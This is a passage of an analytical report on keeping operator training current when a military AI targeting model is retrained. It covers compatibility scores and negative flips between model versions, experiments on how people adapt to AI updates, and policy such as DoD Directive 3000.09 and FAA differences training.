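| Model released every | Trainer refreshed | Age of copy when installed | Average gap in releases | Share of time current |
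|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | every 180 days | 60 days | 0.8 | 22% |
| 14 days | every 180 days | 60 days | 10.7 | 0% |
| 14 days | every 180 days | 3 days | 6.6 | 2.4% |
| 14 days | every 14 days, at an arbitrary point in the release cycle | 3 days | 0.7 | 31% |
| 14 days | after every release | 3 days | 0.2 | 79% |
| 14 days | after every release | 60 days | 4.3 | 0% |

Both rows with a fortnightly refresh and a three-day-old copy require the same work, about 26 refreshes a year. Tying each refresh to a release instead of the calendar raises the share of time the trainer is current from 31 to 79 percent.

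This only works if the trainer team can finish before the next release. With 60 days of preparation, as in the last row, the trainer is never current, and the team has four or five versions in progress at once. The F-35 simulator needed at least 14 months to reach a first working version. A trainer built at that pace would be about 30 releases behind when it opened.

The more often models are released, the less of the time a trainer can be current. If a programme issued a new model every six days, on a cycle like AMMO's, three days of preparation would leave the trainer current only half the time. Trainers for systems that show labels from several models are even harder to keep current. Suppose a system uses three models, each released every 14 days on unrelated dates and each reaching the trainer three days later. Each model would be current for 11 of every 14 days, or 79 percent of the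 time, but all three would be current together only about 49 percent of the time (0.79 cubed).

Real releases would be less regular than this. A new type of mine might prompt three updates in one month and none in the next four. The average gap would stay about the same because it depends only on the average rate of releases, but long quiet periods would leave the trainer current more of the time than the formula predicts.

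### Why the count does not show harm

A trainer that is ten releases behind may be no worse for a particular crew than one that is a single release behind, because some releases change nothing that the crew practises. If developers issue a separate version of the mine-hunting model retrained for rocky seabeds, a crew that works over sand can ignore it. The F-35 site that was due to open five releases behind the jet is a similar case.

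Missing one release can do more harm than missing many. In the crane-truck example, a trainer only one version behind would teach the crew the wrong rule about both crane trucks and tankers.

Later releases can also reverse earlier changes. Suppose release 13 starts labelling tankers as launchers, release 17 corrects this, and the fielded model is release 20. A trainer on release 10 would treat tankers the same way the fielded model does, while a trainer on release 15 would show crews a mistake that no longer happens. Refreshing the second trainer might be more urgent, although it is five releases behind rather than ten.

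The number of versions a trainer has skipped is still useful for planning, because the team can use it to estimate how much work it would take to install them all. It can also be a reason to check for changes, though a low number doesn't mean the changes were small.

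## Measuring what changed between two versions of a model

Two models with the same average accuracy can make quite different mistakes. A rise in accuracy therefore does not show which of a model's answers have changed, and neither does the number of releases. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. Both got 78.3 percent of the test photographs right in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, yet they gave different answers on 10.4 percent of the photographs. If those differences split evenly between gains and losses, as the researchers assume, replacing one network with the other would add new errors on 5.2 percent of the photographs and leave accuracy unchanged.

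Average precision and accuracy, the standard scores for object detectors, also do not measure how far the results of several detectors agree, as Nagao and Machida (2026) point out in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They studied detectors that work side by side in a simulated car, but the point applies equally to an old and a new version of one detector.

### Counting the new errors

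To compare two versions case by case, a developer needs a labelled test set, meaning images in which people have recorded what each object really is. Neither version should have trained on them. Suppose the set contains 1,000 contacts (objects that the sensor has picked up), of which the old version labels 900 correctly and the new one 930. Sorting the contacts by who got them right might give this:

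| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The developer can truthfully report that accuracy rose from 90 to 93 percent, even though retraining introduced 40 new errors while fixing 70 old ones and leaving 30 in place.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, define the compatibility score as

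compatibility score = contacts both versions get right / contacts the old version got right

which here is 860/900, or about 0.96. An update with no new errors would score 1.

A score of 0.96 is less reassuring than it looks, because the new version makes only 70 errors in total. Even if all 70 were new, the score would still be 830/900, or about 0.92. For this reason Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, add a second score, the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. In the example it is 30/70, or 0.43. The other 40 errors, or 57 percent, will be unfamiliar to a crew that trained on the old version. An instructor would probably learn more from the second score than from the first.

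Yan and colleagues instead divide the new errors in the same table by all the contacts, which gives a negative flip rate of 40/1,000, or 4 percent. They also compare that rate with the rate expected by chance. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the new version would get 7 percent of the old version's 900 right answers wrong, which is 63 contacts. The actual number is 40, about 63 percent of that, so the two versions share some of their weaknesses.

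Churn is the share of contacts on which the two versions give different labels, whether or not either is right. It is at least 11 percent here (the 70 fixes and the 40 new errors), and higher if some of the 30 remaining errors changed from one wrong label to another. The compatibility score leaves out the fixes, but they also matter in training, because a crew that learned to doubt the old version on crane trucks has to unlearn that doubt once the new version labels them correctly.

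The score also treats all right answers alike, whether or not the crew relied on them. Bansal and colleagues therefore distinguish compatibility with the old model from compatibility with a particular user's mental model, which counts only the right answers that the user trusted. If a crew already double-checks every contact beyond five kilometres, and 25 of the 40 new errors are beyond that range, only the other 15 could catch the crew unawares. Few programmes will know their crews' beliefs that precisely, so developers can usually compute only the version that ignores them.

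A detector needs a stricter rule, under which a detection is correct only if its box overlaps the real object closely enough, its label is right and its score is above the display threshold. False alarms on empty ground need a separate list, because a table of real objects has no row for a shadow that the new version labels as a launcher.

### Finding the pattern in the new errors

An instructor can use the 40 new errors once someone has sorted them by target type, range, viewing angle, weather and confidence. If 25 of them are fuel tankers, and 21 of those tankers are side-on to the camera, the instructor can teach trainees about that specific weakness. The sorting has to include error rates as well as counts, because 25 errors among 30 tankers are much more serious than 25 among 600.

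Srivastava and colleagues showed that a model's overall accuracy can rise while its accuracy on some classes falls sharply. They simulated an update to a program that reads printed and handwritten characters, training the second version on five times as many images but swapping some labels between look-alike characters, as careless annotators might. Overall accuracy rose from 64 to 77 percent, while accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89 to 10 percent. That fall was predictable, because the researchers had swapped labels between the digit 0 and the letter "o". But accuracy on the capital Z also fell, from 79 to 21 percent, even though they had not changed its labels. A tester who checked only the characters with suspect labels would have missed the drop on Z.

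Sorting results by target type alone can miss a problem too. In another of their experiments, the researchers trained a model to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then corrupted the labels of comedy reviews in the new training data. Over part of the range they tested, accuracy rose for both positive and negative reviews but fell for comedies. A targeting model could likewise improve on tankers overall while getting worse on tankers seen from above, and nobody would notice without sorting the results by viewing angle.

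Confidence is a weaker guide to new errors. Srivastava and colleagues found that new errors tended to have low confidence scores, with exceptions. Yan and colleagues found that uncertainty was higher among new errors but did not cleanly separate them from other cases. Training the model one extra time and checking where the two copies disagree may work better. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that, on every dataset tested, this identified the cases likely to change on retraining better than a single model's uncertainty did. The data came from chemistry, so someone would need to repeat the test on images.

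### When the label stays the same but the screen changes

An update can change what operators see without changing any labels, because of the confidence threshold. Suppose the old version labels a real launcher correctly at 85 percent confidence and the new version labels it correctly at 76 percent. With the slider at 80, the launcher no longer appears on the screen, but comparing the labels would show no change.

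The effect on the compatibility score can be large. In the 1,000-contact example, suppose the old version labels 900 contacts correctly, 800 of them with at least 80 percent confidence. The new version mislabels 30 of those 800 and labels another 90 correctly but with confidence below 80 percent. An operator with the slider at 80 still sees a correct label on 680 of the 800, so the compatibility score for what appears on the screen is 0.85 rather than 0.96, with most of the loss due to lower confidence scores.

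*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) also counts each lost correct answer as a negative flip, even though the answering model stays fixed and the researchers add only a threshold below which it withholds its answer. *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, an engineering post from Sift, a fraud-detection firm that sells confidence scores, explains that most of its customers' uses are sensitive to shifts in the distribution of scores when a new model launches.

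If every score fell by a similar amount, recalibrating the model or moving the slider would restore most of the display, but no single setting would restore it if scores fell for launchers and rose for trucks. The safest course is to repeat the comparison at each threshold crews use.

### How many new errors updates produce

Most published measurements come from image classifiers, which label a whole picture. The numbers below are for updates made without special treatment, such as retraining that penalises new errors. Yan and colleagues and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* report error rates and negative flip rates, from which the compatibility scores can be calculated. Srivastava and colleagues report compatibility scores directly.

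| What changed between versions | Accuracy, old to new | Compatibility score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but chance (credit-risk data) | 70.5% to 70.5% | 0.95 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Nothing but chance (ImageNet) | 69.8% to 69.7% | 0.91 | Yan and colleagues |
| Twice as many images per class (ImageNet) | 71.4% to 76.4% | 0.94 | Yan and colleagues |
| 500 classes increased to 1,000 (ImageNet) | 80.7% to 76.4% | 0.90 | Yan and colleagues |
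| New classes added (ImageNet) | 74.5% to 71.6% | 0.88 | *Mitigating Negative Flips* |
| New classes added (CIFAR100, small photographs) | 66.7% to 59.6% | 0.79 | *Mitigating Negative Flips* |

For the updates that added classes, accuracy and compatibility cover only the original classes, which are the ones a crew trained on the old version would care about.

When the same network was trained twice on the same ImageNet photographs, the second version misclassified about 9 percent of the photographs the first had classified correctly. Doubling the training data caused a smaller loss, but that test used a different network design, so the two results are not a clean comparison. Still, they show that a minor retraining can produce more than minor changes. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language models, found that updates with smaller gains in performance produced more new errors. If targeting models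 behave the same way, a programme that retrains every fortnight for small improvements could leave crews repeatedly learning the model's new mistakes while its accuracy barely changes.

Developers can limit this by starting from the old version's weights instead of training from scratch. Srivastava and colleagues found that doing so consistently improved compatibility, though new errors remained. Yan and colleagues also found new errors in models trained this way.

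Some of these errors come from the new data and some from chance. A developer can estimate how many come from chance by retraining on the old data and counting the new errors, as Srivastava and colleagues did to set their baseline. They also repeated this on the credit data with many pairs of models. The cases that changed in at least one pair eventually made up about 40 percent of the test set, and the lists for two pairs could have no cases in common. A list of new errors therefore describes only one pair of versions, and each release needs a new list.

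These rates are probably higher than a good targeting model would produce. A model with ten classes and 95 percent accuracy can make new errors on at most 5 percent of contacts, and that limit was far higher for the ImageNet models.

Recent work on detectors mostly gives examples rather than rates. *VILOD* (2025) describes an animal detector that its developer retrained in rounds as people labelled more images. After one round, the spread of confidence scores suggested an improvement, but the detector was calling some rhinos elephants even in clear, well-lit pictures, in one case with 60 percent confidence. The developer would have to run the previous version on the same pictures to tell whether these errors were new or had previously gone unnoticed.

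Bansal and colleagues made the best-known early measurements, in a paper that also tested how people cope with an update. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The second classifier was better on all three datasets, which covered reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to 0.76 for a neural network, both on the hospital data.

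The 0.40 is an extreme case, unlikely in a routine retraining. The second classifier had 25 times as much data as the first. With only 200 examples, the first classifier depended heavily on which patients were included, and some of its right answers would have been lucky, so a better model would not necessarily repeat them. A targeting model already trained on tens of thousands of images depends much less on which ones were included, so adding a few thousand more should change its answers less.

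The 0.40 is also hard to interpret because Bansal and colleagues measured improvement by how well each classifier ranked patients by risk, and a classifier can rank better while labelling fewer patients correctly at its chosen cut-off. If the first classifier was right about two-thirds of patients, a score of 0.40 means the second was wrong about at least 40 percent of all patients. Part of the incompatibility may therefore come from where the cut-off was set.

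### Small test sets and rare targets

The 1,000-contact example is large enough to support its main conclusions. Random variation would put the compatibility score between about 0.94 and 0.97, and a split of 70 fixes to 40 new errors would be very unlikely if the new version were no better than the old.

Smaller changes take more data to measure. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) describes a change that affects 0.1 percent of examples. A test set of 10,000 would contain ten cases on which the versions differ, and the new version would have to do better on nine of them for the result to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. With 100 differences it would have to do better on 59, and with 1,000 it would have to do better on 527.

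Sorting the errors by target type and viewing conditions makes the shortage of data worse. Six target types, three ranges, four viewing angles and three kinds of weather make 216 combinations, so 1,000 contacts would leave an average of fewer than five for each, and some combinations will look bad by chance. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares revisions of learned models test by test, treats a newly failing test as a reason to inspect the model rather than proof of a fault. A cluster of new errors deserves the same caution until someone has checked it on fresh images.

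Rare targets pose the opposite danger, because a small test can easily miss a real problem. If the new version gets all 20 tankers in a test set right, its true error rate on tankers could still be as high as 14 percent, since a model with that error rate would get 20 in a row right about one time in 20. Ruling out an error rate above 1 percent takes about 300 tankers with no mistakes. These must be separate sightings, because 300 consecutive video frames of one parked tanker provide little more evidence than a single frame. For a new enemy launcher, there may not be 300 images of any kind.

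A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use and over time. Cormier and colleagues warn that developers who try many changes against the same set will eventually find one that looks good by luck, and that the set becomes less representative as real conditions change. In a pipeline that turns field footage into training data, someone has to keep the test images out of the next round of training, or the new version will look better than it is.

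### Wrong labels and missing labels

The labels in the test set can be wrong too. *SULAND v2* (2026) describes a revised set of labels for images of surface landmines. Grading the same detections against the revised labels instead of the old ones changed the measured performance substantially. A developer who corrects the labels between two releases, and grades each version against the labels in use at the time, could report new errors that come only from the change in labels. Both versions need grading against the same set of labels.

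Poor labels can also create a false pattern. In *VibE* (2025), an expert examined a group of images on which a detector seemed unusually weak. The images showed fruit in markets, and annotators had boxed groups of similar objects inconsistently. Rows of parked vehicles could easily cause the same problem.

Footage from the field usually has no labels, but developers can still measure churn on it because they need only the two versions' answers. Cormier and colleagues describe running both versions on as many as a billion unlabelled examples and having people label only those on which the versions differ. This works well for finding new errors, since the versions always disagree on a contact that the old one got right and the new one gets wrong. In the 1,000-contact example, people would have to label between 110 and 140 contacts to find all 40 new errors. To compute the compatibility score,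 they would also need to label a random sample of the contacts on which the versions agree, to estimate how many of those answers are right.

The amount of labelling needed depends on how much the two versions differ. If accuracy rises from 90 to 91 percent and the new version only fixes old errors, Cormier and colleagues calculate that ten labelled differences are enough to show the improvement. If the new version fixes every old error but makes entirely new ones, showing the same improvement takes almost 1,000 labelled differences.

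*BMD-45* (2026), a collection of traffic-camera images, measures disagreement between vehicle detectors by comparing how many boxes each one draws for each class. This is quick and needs no labels, but if an image contained two trucks and each version of a model detected a different one, the counts would match. Matching the boxes by position would reveal the difference.

Labelling disagreements between the versions still depends on people who can tell what each object was. An analyst looking at the same blurred frame may also mistake an inflatable decoy for a launcher and record the new version's error as a fix. Programmes can avoid this where another sensor or a later inspection gives a better view of the object, but those contacts are likely to be the easier ones.

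## What practice against an old version does to operators

After the update, the crew in the crane-truck example is prone to two errors. It accepts the label "launcher" on fuel tankers, where the new version has become unreliable, and it overrides the label on launchers that resemble crane trucks, where the new version has improved.

Crews are more likely to find out that they wrongly accepted a label than that they wrongly rejected one. If a crew strikes a mislabeled tanker, a review of the footage may trace the mistake to the label. When a crew dismisses a correct label, the launcher drives away, and usually nothing shows that the label was right. Misplaced distrust may therefore last longer than misplaced trust.

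### Negative transfer and negative training

Psychologists call it negative transfer when earlier learning makes a new task harder. The effect tends to be strongest when the cue stays the same but the right response changes. A driver who switches to a car with the indicator stalk on the other side may keep turning on the wipers at junctions, even after noticing the difference. In laboratory experiments, people learn a list of word pairs, then learn new partners for the same first words. They usually take longer to learn the second list than people whose first list used different words.

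A retrained targeting model can create the same conditions, because the word "launcher" looks the same on screen but the right response to it has changed. The driver's trouble with the wipers also suggests that telling crews about a change may not be enough to break the habit.

The armed forces have a similar term, negative training, which Maj. Gen. Marke Gibson used when he warned Congress about simulators that fall behind their aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Focus on the Positive*, he meant pilots who know the real aircraft and then use a simulator that does not reproduce it accurately. He added in his written statement that security rules protecting an advanced fighter's design can also degrade a simulator's performance.

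The pilots in Gibson's example can tell that something is wrong, but a crew that has used the targeting model only in a trainer has nothing to compare it with. His term also describes a mismatch between two machines, whereas negative transfer is an effect on a person. Only an experiment can show whether a mismatched trainer leaves crews with a harmful habit.

### An experiment with boxes

Bansal and colleagues tested how people cope with an AI update by hiring workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a game set on an assembly line. A box appeared, and an AI adviser labelled it defective or not defective. The worker could accept the label or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16.

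The researchers generated the true answers at random, so nobody could become good at judging boxes. Workers could only learn when to trust Marvin, whose mistakes followed a hidden rule. For instance, Marvin might be wrong about every box that was both blue and square. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at the start, and at that rate a worker who accepted every label would break even. To make money, workers had to figure out the rule from the result they saw after each decision.

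At the 75th of the game's 150 decisions, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 percent of the time. For one group of workers, the rule behind its mistakes stayed the same. For another, the rule became narrower, so Marvin might now be wrong only about blue squares that were also small. A worker who still distrusted every blue square would press "compute" more often than necessary but would not lose money. A third group got an incompatible update, in which the rule covered some boxes Marvin had previously labelled correctly.

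Compatible updates improved the workers' scores. The incompatible update left workers worse off than if Marvin had stayed at 80 percent, because they had to relearn when to trust it. Their performance dropped after the change and then levelled off. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), a paper on how updates confuse users, describes the same pattern, with performance eventually returning to its earlier level as people revise their beliefs.

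### What an outdated rule costs

The game's payoffs show when a habit of accepting labels stops being worthwhile. If Marvin is right about a kind of box with probability p, accepting its label earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Suppose an update lowers Marvin's accuracy on green boxes from 95 to 70 percent. A worker who keeps accepting those labels goes from gaining 3 cents per decision to losing 2. If the update also raises accuracy on red boxes from 70 to 95 percent, a worker who keeps pressing "compute" on them earns nothing where accepting would earn 3 cents. In this game, then, unnecessary distrust costs slightly more than unwarranted trust when each is compared with the best choice available.

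Under the same payoffs, a more accurate adviser can leave a trained worker much worse off. Suppose the old Marvin gets 20 of 100 boxes wrong, all of them blue squares, and a worker has learned this rule perfectly. The new Marvin gets only 15 wrong. The worker's earnings in the table are calculated from the payoffs and are not results from the experiment.

| Version of Marvin | Worker follows the old rule | Worker accepts every label | Worker has learned the new rule |
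|---|---|---|---|
| Old, wrong about 20 boxes | $3.20 | $0.00 | – |
| New, wrong about 15 of the same 20 | $3.20 | $1.00 | $3.40 |
| New, wrong about 15 different boxes | $0.20 | $1.00 | $3.40 |

When all the mistakes are new, the trained worker earns less than an untrained one who accepts everything. After the update, the worker earns $3.00 less than before for every 100 boxes judged by the old rule. With the new rule, the worker earns only 20 cents more per 100 boxes than before the update, so making up each $3.00 loss would take 1,500 boxes. If the developer changed the model again before then, the worker would have been better off without the update.

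Few updates replace every old mistake with a new one. In the earlier comparison of two targeting models on 1,000 contacts, accuracy rose from 90 to 93 percent, and 40 of the new version's 70 errors were new. Under the game's payoffs, a crew that knew exactly which contacts the old version got wrong would earn $36.00 before the update. After the update, it would earn $28.00 if it kept using its old rule, $26.00 if it accepted every label, and $37.20 if it had learned the new rule. In this case, outdated practice would be slightly better than none but much worse than current practice.

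The stakes are different for weapon crews. Accepting a label without checking it is worthwhile only if the model's accuracy is above L/(G + L), where G is the gain from accepting a right label and L is the loss from accepting a wrong one. If commanders considered a strike on a civilian tanker 99 times as bad as a strike on a launcher is good, crews should skip the check only if labels are more than 99 percent accurate. A fall in accuracy from 95 to 70 percent would not change what crews should do, because they should check the labels at either level. A fall from 99.5 to 98 percent would make a previously sound habit of skipping the check harmful, but a test set with only a few dozen tankers could easily miss that fall.

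In the game, checking is also always possible and never wrong. A real crew may be short of time or have only a blurred image, so it might reasonably accept labels at a lower accuracy than this formula implies.

### How far the result carries over to weapon crews

Bansal's workers were novices by design. An experienced operator can often see that the vehicle is a tanker, whatever the label says, which should make crews less vulnerable. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) cites earlier research in which people with enough expertise adjusted their trust as they watched a model perform.

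Experience may also make the habit harder to break. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* argues that updates cause the most trouble for users who already know a system and are confident about when to rely on it. Bansal's workers had made only 75 decisions when Marvin changed, while a crew may have trained for weeks.

Probably the greatest difference is that the workers saw at once whether they had gained or lost money, while a weapon crew may never find out whether a vehicle it reported was a launcher, especially if another unit made the strike or nobody returned to the site. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) summarises research by Lu and Yin, who found that people with limited feedback on performance fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on a model too much or too little. Crews could therefore take much longer to relearn than the workers did, and some might never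 manage it.

Even with continued practice, recovery can be slow. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment that lowered the quality of an AI's advice after 20 trials. Participants' share of advantageous moves fell from 0.70 in the ten trials before the change to 0.21 in the next five, and recovered only to 0.33 in the five after that. Of the 48 people whose earlier performance was good enough to analyse individually, four (8.3 percent) got back to at least 90 percent of their own baseline.

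People's answers before they saw the advice barely changed, so the problem came from how they used the advice. However, the researchers made the AI worse, whereas Marvin became more accurate. Scores may have failed to recover fully partly because the advice was bad, and even a perfectly adjusted user could not have reached the old score with it. Ten trials also gave people little time to adjust.

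The mistakes of a real targeting model are harder to describe than Marvin's. It might mislabel most tankers seen from the side, some seen from above and a few other trucks. Bansal and colleagues found that workers learned Marvin's weaknesses more easily when its errors followed a rule with fewer features and no randomness. A crew would find it hard to learn a new pattern as complicated as the tanker one after an update, but it may have learned the old pattern only roughly and so have less to unlearn.

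An experiment closer to a military setting supports the idea that crews benefit from knowing a model's weaknesses. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people worked with an AI agent on a fast-paced surveillance and reconnaissance task. Some read documentation about the agent beforehand, some trained alongside it, and the rest had no preparation. Both prepared groups developed sophisticated ways of working with the agent sooner than the unprepared group. The most valuable information included how the agent made decisions and what it did better or worse than a person. Retraining can make this kind of information out of date.

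The people who had read the documentation adopted these strategies fastest, but they also became too cautious to score highly. A written warning about a targeting model might similarly lead a crew to override labels it should accept. But Bowers and colleagues did not change the agent partway through, and none of these experiments trained military operators on one version of a model and tested them on another.

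### What people notice when a model changes

An experiment with face recognition suggests that crews often would not notice that a model had changed, though noticing might help them protect themselves. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to find matches for portraits from the American Civil War. Each person made eight searches, while the software switched at random between a model from 2017 and one from 2021. After every search but the first, participants judged whether it had used the same model as the previous search.

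They were right 49 percent of the time, about the same as chance. They noticed 57 percent of the real changes, but they also reported a change 62 percent of the time when the model had stayed the same. The two models should have been easy to tell apart on the screen, because the old one returned an average of 378 possible matches per search and the new one returned 20. An operator whose model mislabels one more kind of truck than before has much less evidence of a change.

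Announcing an update solves only part of the problem, because people tend to assume that a new version is better. Halfway through a series of 30 decisions about whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default, Wang and Yin told participants that the model had been updated. All participants saw the same recommendations, and only the explanations shown with them differed. Although participants never learned which answers were right, those who noticed a bigger change in the explanations tended to believe that the model had become more accurate.

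Participants' reported trust was also a poor guide to what they did. In the loan task, trust rose when the new reasons fitted common sense better and fell when they fitted it worse, but there was no reliable change in how often people followed the recommendations in either case. Instructors who want to know whether an update has affected a crew should therefore look at which labels the crew accepts, since its answers to a trust questionnaire could mislead them.

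People can also misjudge an update after seeing the new version at work. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected a software agent as it moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, the researchers swapped in a new version of the agent. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

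Some participants saw the two versions on the same layout they had used for their corrections. When the new version was worse across a range of layouts, these participants made the right choice only 42 percent of the time. Others saw a layout on which the two versions' scores differed as much as possible, and chose correctly 73 percent of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking them would not have shown which kind worked better.

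A crew could easily be in the same position as the participants who saw the familiar layout. If an instructor demonstrates the retrained targeting model with the old crane-truck exercise, the crew will see that the model no longer makes its old mistake and may conclude that it has improved in general. The participants were not experts, and a grid with coloured balls is much simpler than drone footage, but a convincing demonstration of a real improvement could mislead experienced operators too.

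### When old practice does little harm

Crews can practise radio procedure and shift handovers on any version of the targeting model, and some habits for judging labels also carry over. A crew that has learned to compare every "launcher" label with a second view of the vehicle will catch a mislabelled tanker whichever version it trained on. But it will also spend time checking labels that no longer need it. In Bansal's game, a worker who always pressed "compute" instead of accepting the model's recommendation earned nothing.

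Many changes in accuracy also leave the right response the same. If an update lowers accuracy on a kind of box from 95 to 90 percent, accepting the label still earns the worker 2 cents on average. That is a cent less than before, but the worker could not earn more by giving up the habit. Practice on the old version does harm only when accuracy for some class crosses the point at which a crew should switch between accepting and checking, and the crew meets that class often enough for the mistakes to matter.

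Mohanty and colleagues provide some evidence that even a large unannounced change can be harmless. With the new face-recognition model, participants found 63 percent of the true matches among the results, up from 56 percent with the old one. About 81 percent of the matches they claimed were correct with either model. When the results contained no true match, they wrongly claimed one slightly more often with the new model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

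The experiment was a weak test of negative transfer, because the models alternated at random over eight searches and participants had no time to form a habit with either. It does suggest that people may not benefit fully from a better model. In a separate benchmark, the new model found 76 percent of the true matches and the old one 54 percent, a much larger improvement than the participants achieved.

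Wang and Yin found that people followed a model's recommendations about as often after an update as before it. This is reassuring only for updates that change a model's stated reasons but not its answers. They did not test an update that makes a targeting model label tankers as launchers.

Some operators may have no old rule to unlearn. After the first 15 decisions in each of Wang and Yin's experiments, participants answered three questions about patterns they had just seen repeatedly. Only 27 to 29 percent got all three right. They were online workers whose sessions typically lasted about 12 minutes, and a crew on a long course would presumably learn more. But a crew that never learned from its training where the old version went wrong will have little to unlearn after an update, and as much to learn about the new version as any beginner.

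## Deciding which updates require operators to train again

Crews that trained again after every release would have little time for anything else, but without any retraining they would eventually be following rules about a model no longer in use. Someone therefore has to decide for each release whether the changes justify taking crews away from other work. American weapons policy requires the armed services to train operators but leaves that decision open. Civil aviation has a graded method for making such decisions, and the U.S. medical-device regulator can approve a series of model changes in advance.

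### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on weapons that find or select targets is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon whose targeting model suggests targets for a crew to choose from is semi-autonomous. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a model on an unarmed mine-hunting drone. Software that serves many weapons, such as Maven Smart System, is harder to classify. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, treating a kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system would require a new definition.

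The services must certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. They must also "periodically review" that training, so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to fool it. Commanders in the field must use the weapon consistently with that training.

The directive requires further testing when a weapon is changed after its initial operational testing, to confirm that the changes have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must also identify "new operating states and other relevant changes". An operating state describes the system's status, so a retrained model could start labelling tankers as launchers without the system entering a new operating state. That error might count as a relevant change, but the directive does not define the term.

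Senior officials must approve a weapon again when its new algorithms, targets or operating environment differ so substantially from the old ones that the earlier approval no longer covers them. But this rule applies only to certain autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, however much a developer changes the model.

The directive doesn't mention training simulators, so it sets no deadline for updating them. It requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, but the services need only review the training "periodically", with no maximum interval. The nearest thing to a deadline is the separate Air Force rule that staff check simulators at least once every 48 months.

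### The overdue revision

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to the IANS news agency report *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which draws on the Washington Post. The latest version known to be in force is from January 2023, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists as the most recent update.

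An annual review would give the Pentagon a regular chance to add a deadline for trainers, but the revision could also weaken the existing duties. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement.

A more recent Pentagon memo, on counter-drone weapons, comes closer to a rule for updates. Under the version signed in September 2026, a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Nobody can tell whether a retrained model is a material change without first measuring its new errors. The memo also makes training one of the conditions for counting a delivery as a success.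 Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the defence secretary issued a corrected copy in November.

Some programmes may not collect the information they need to decide which updates require operators to train again. GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including systems that identify targets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some of the ten were at an early stage, so their teams may not have decided yet.

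Britain's position is similar. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires personnel to understand the systems they use as well as their role requires, which may include knowing how a system performs and how it can fail. It also requires suitable training, but sets no deadline for repeating it after an update. NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI call for testing throughout a system's life, but set no schedule for retraining operators. No international protocol is dedicated to autonomous weapons. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva agreed only to continue work for two more years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

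### How civil aviation grades differences

Airlines face a similar decision when a manufacturer changes an aircraft that their pilots already fly. In the United States, a Flight Standardization Board of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compares the new variant with the old one and sets the minimum differences training, which is short and covers only what distinguishes the two. The FAA's guidance, Advisory Circular 120-53B, defines five levels of this training.

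| Level | What triggers it | Minimum training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots need to know about a difference, and will handle it correctly once told | Self-study, such as a bulletin or manual page |
| B | Pilots need help to understand a difference, but no new skill | A lecture, video or computer course |
| C | Pilots must practise using a particular system or procedure | A device that reproduces that system |
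| D | Pilots must practise whole tasks that combine knowledge, skill and flying | A device that can reproduce flight manoeuvres |
| E | The differences are so great that pilots need a realistic flying environment to master them | A full flight simulator or the aircraft, and a new type rating |

A type rating is a pilot's qualification to fly a particular kind of aircraft. Up to Level D, pilots can keep their existing rating.

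The manufacturer lists every difference in design, systems and manoeuvres, and notes whether each one affects how the aircraft flies or what pilots must do. It then proposes a level of training. The board can test the proposal with pilots qualified on the old aircraft. In one test, they fly the new variant without training on its differences, to see whether it handles similarly enough. In another, they complete the proposed training and then take a check. A failure in either test can lead to Level E.

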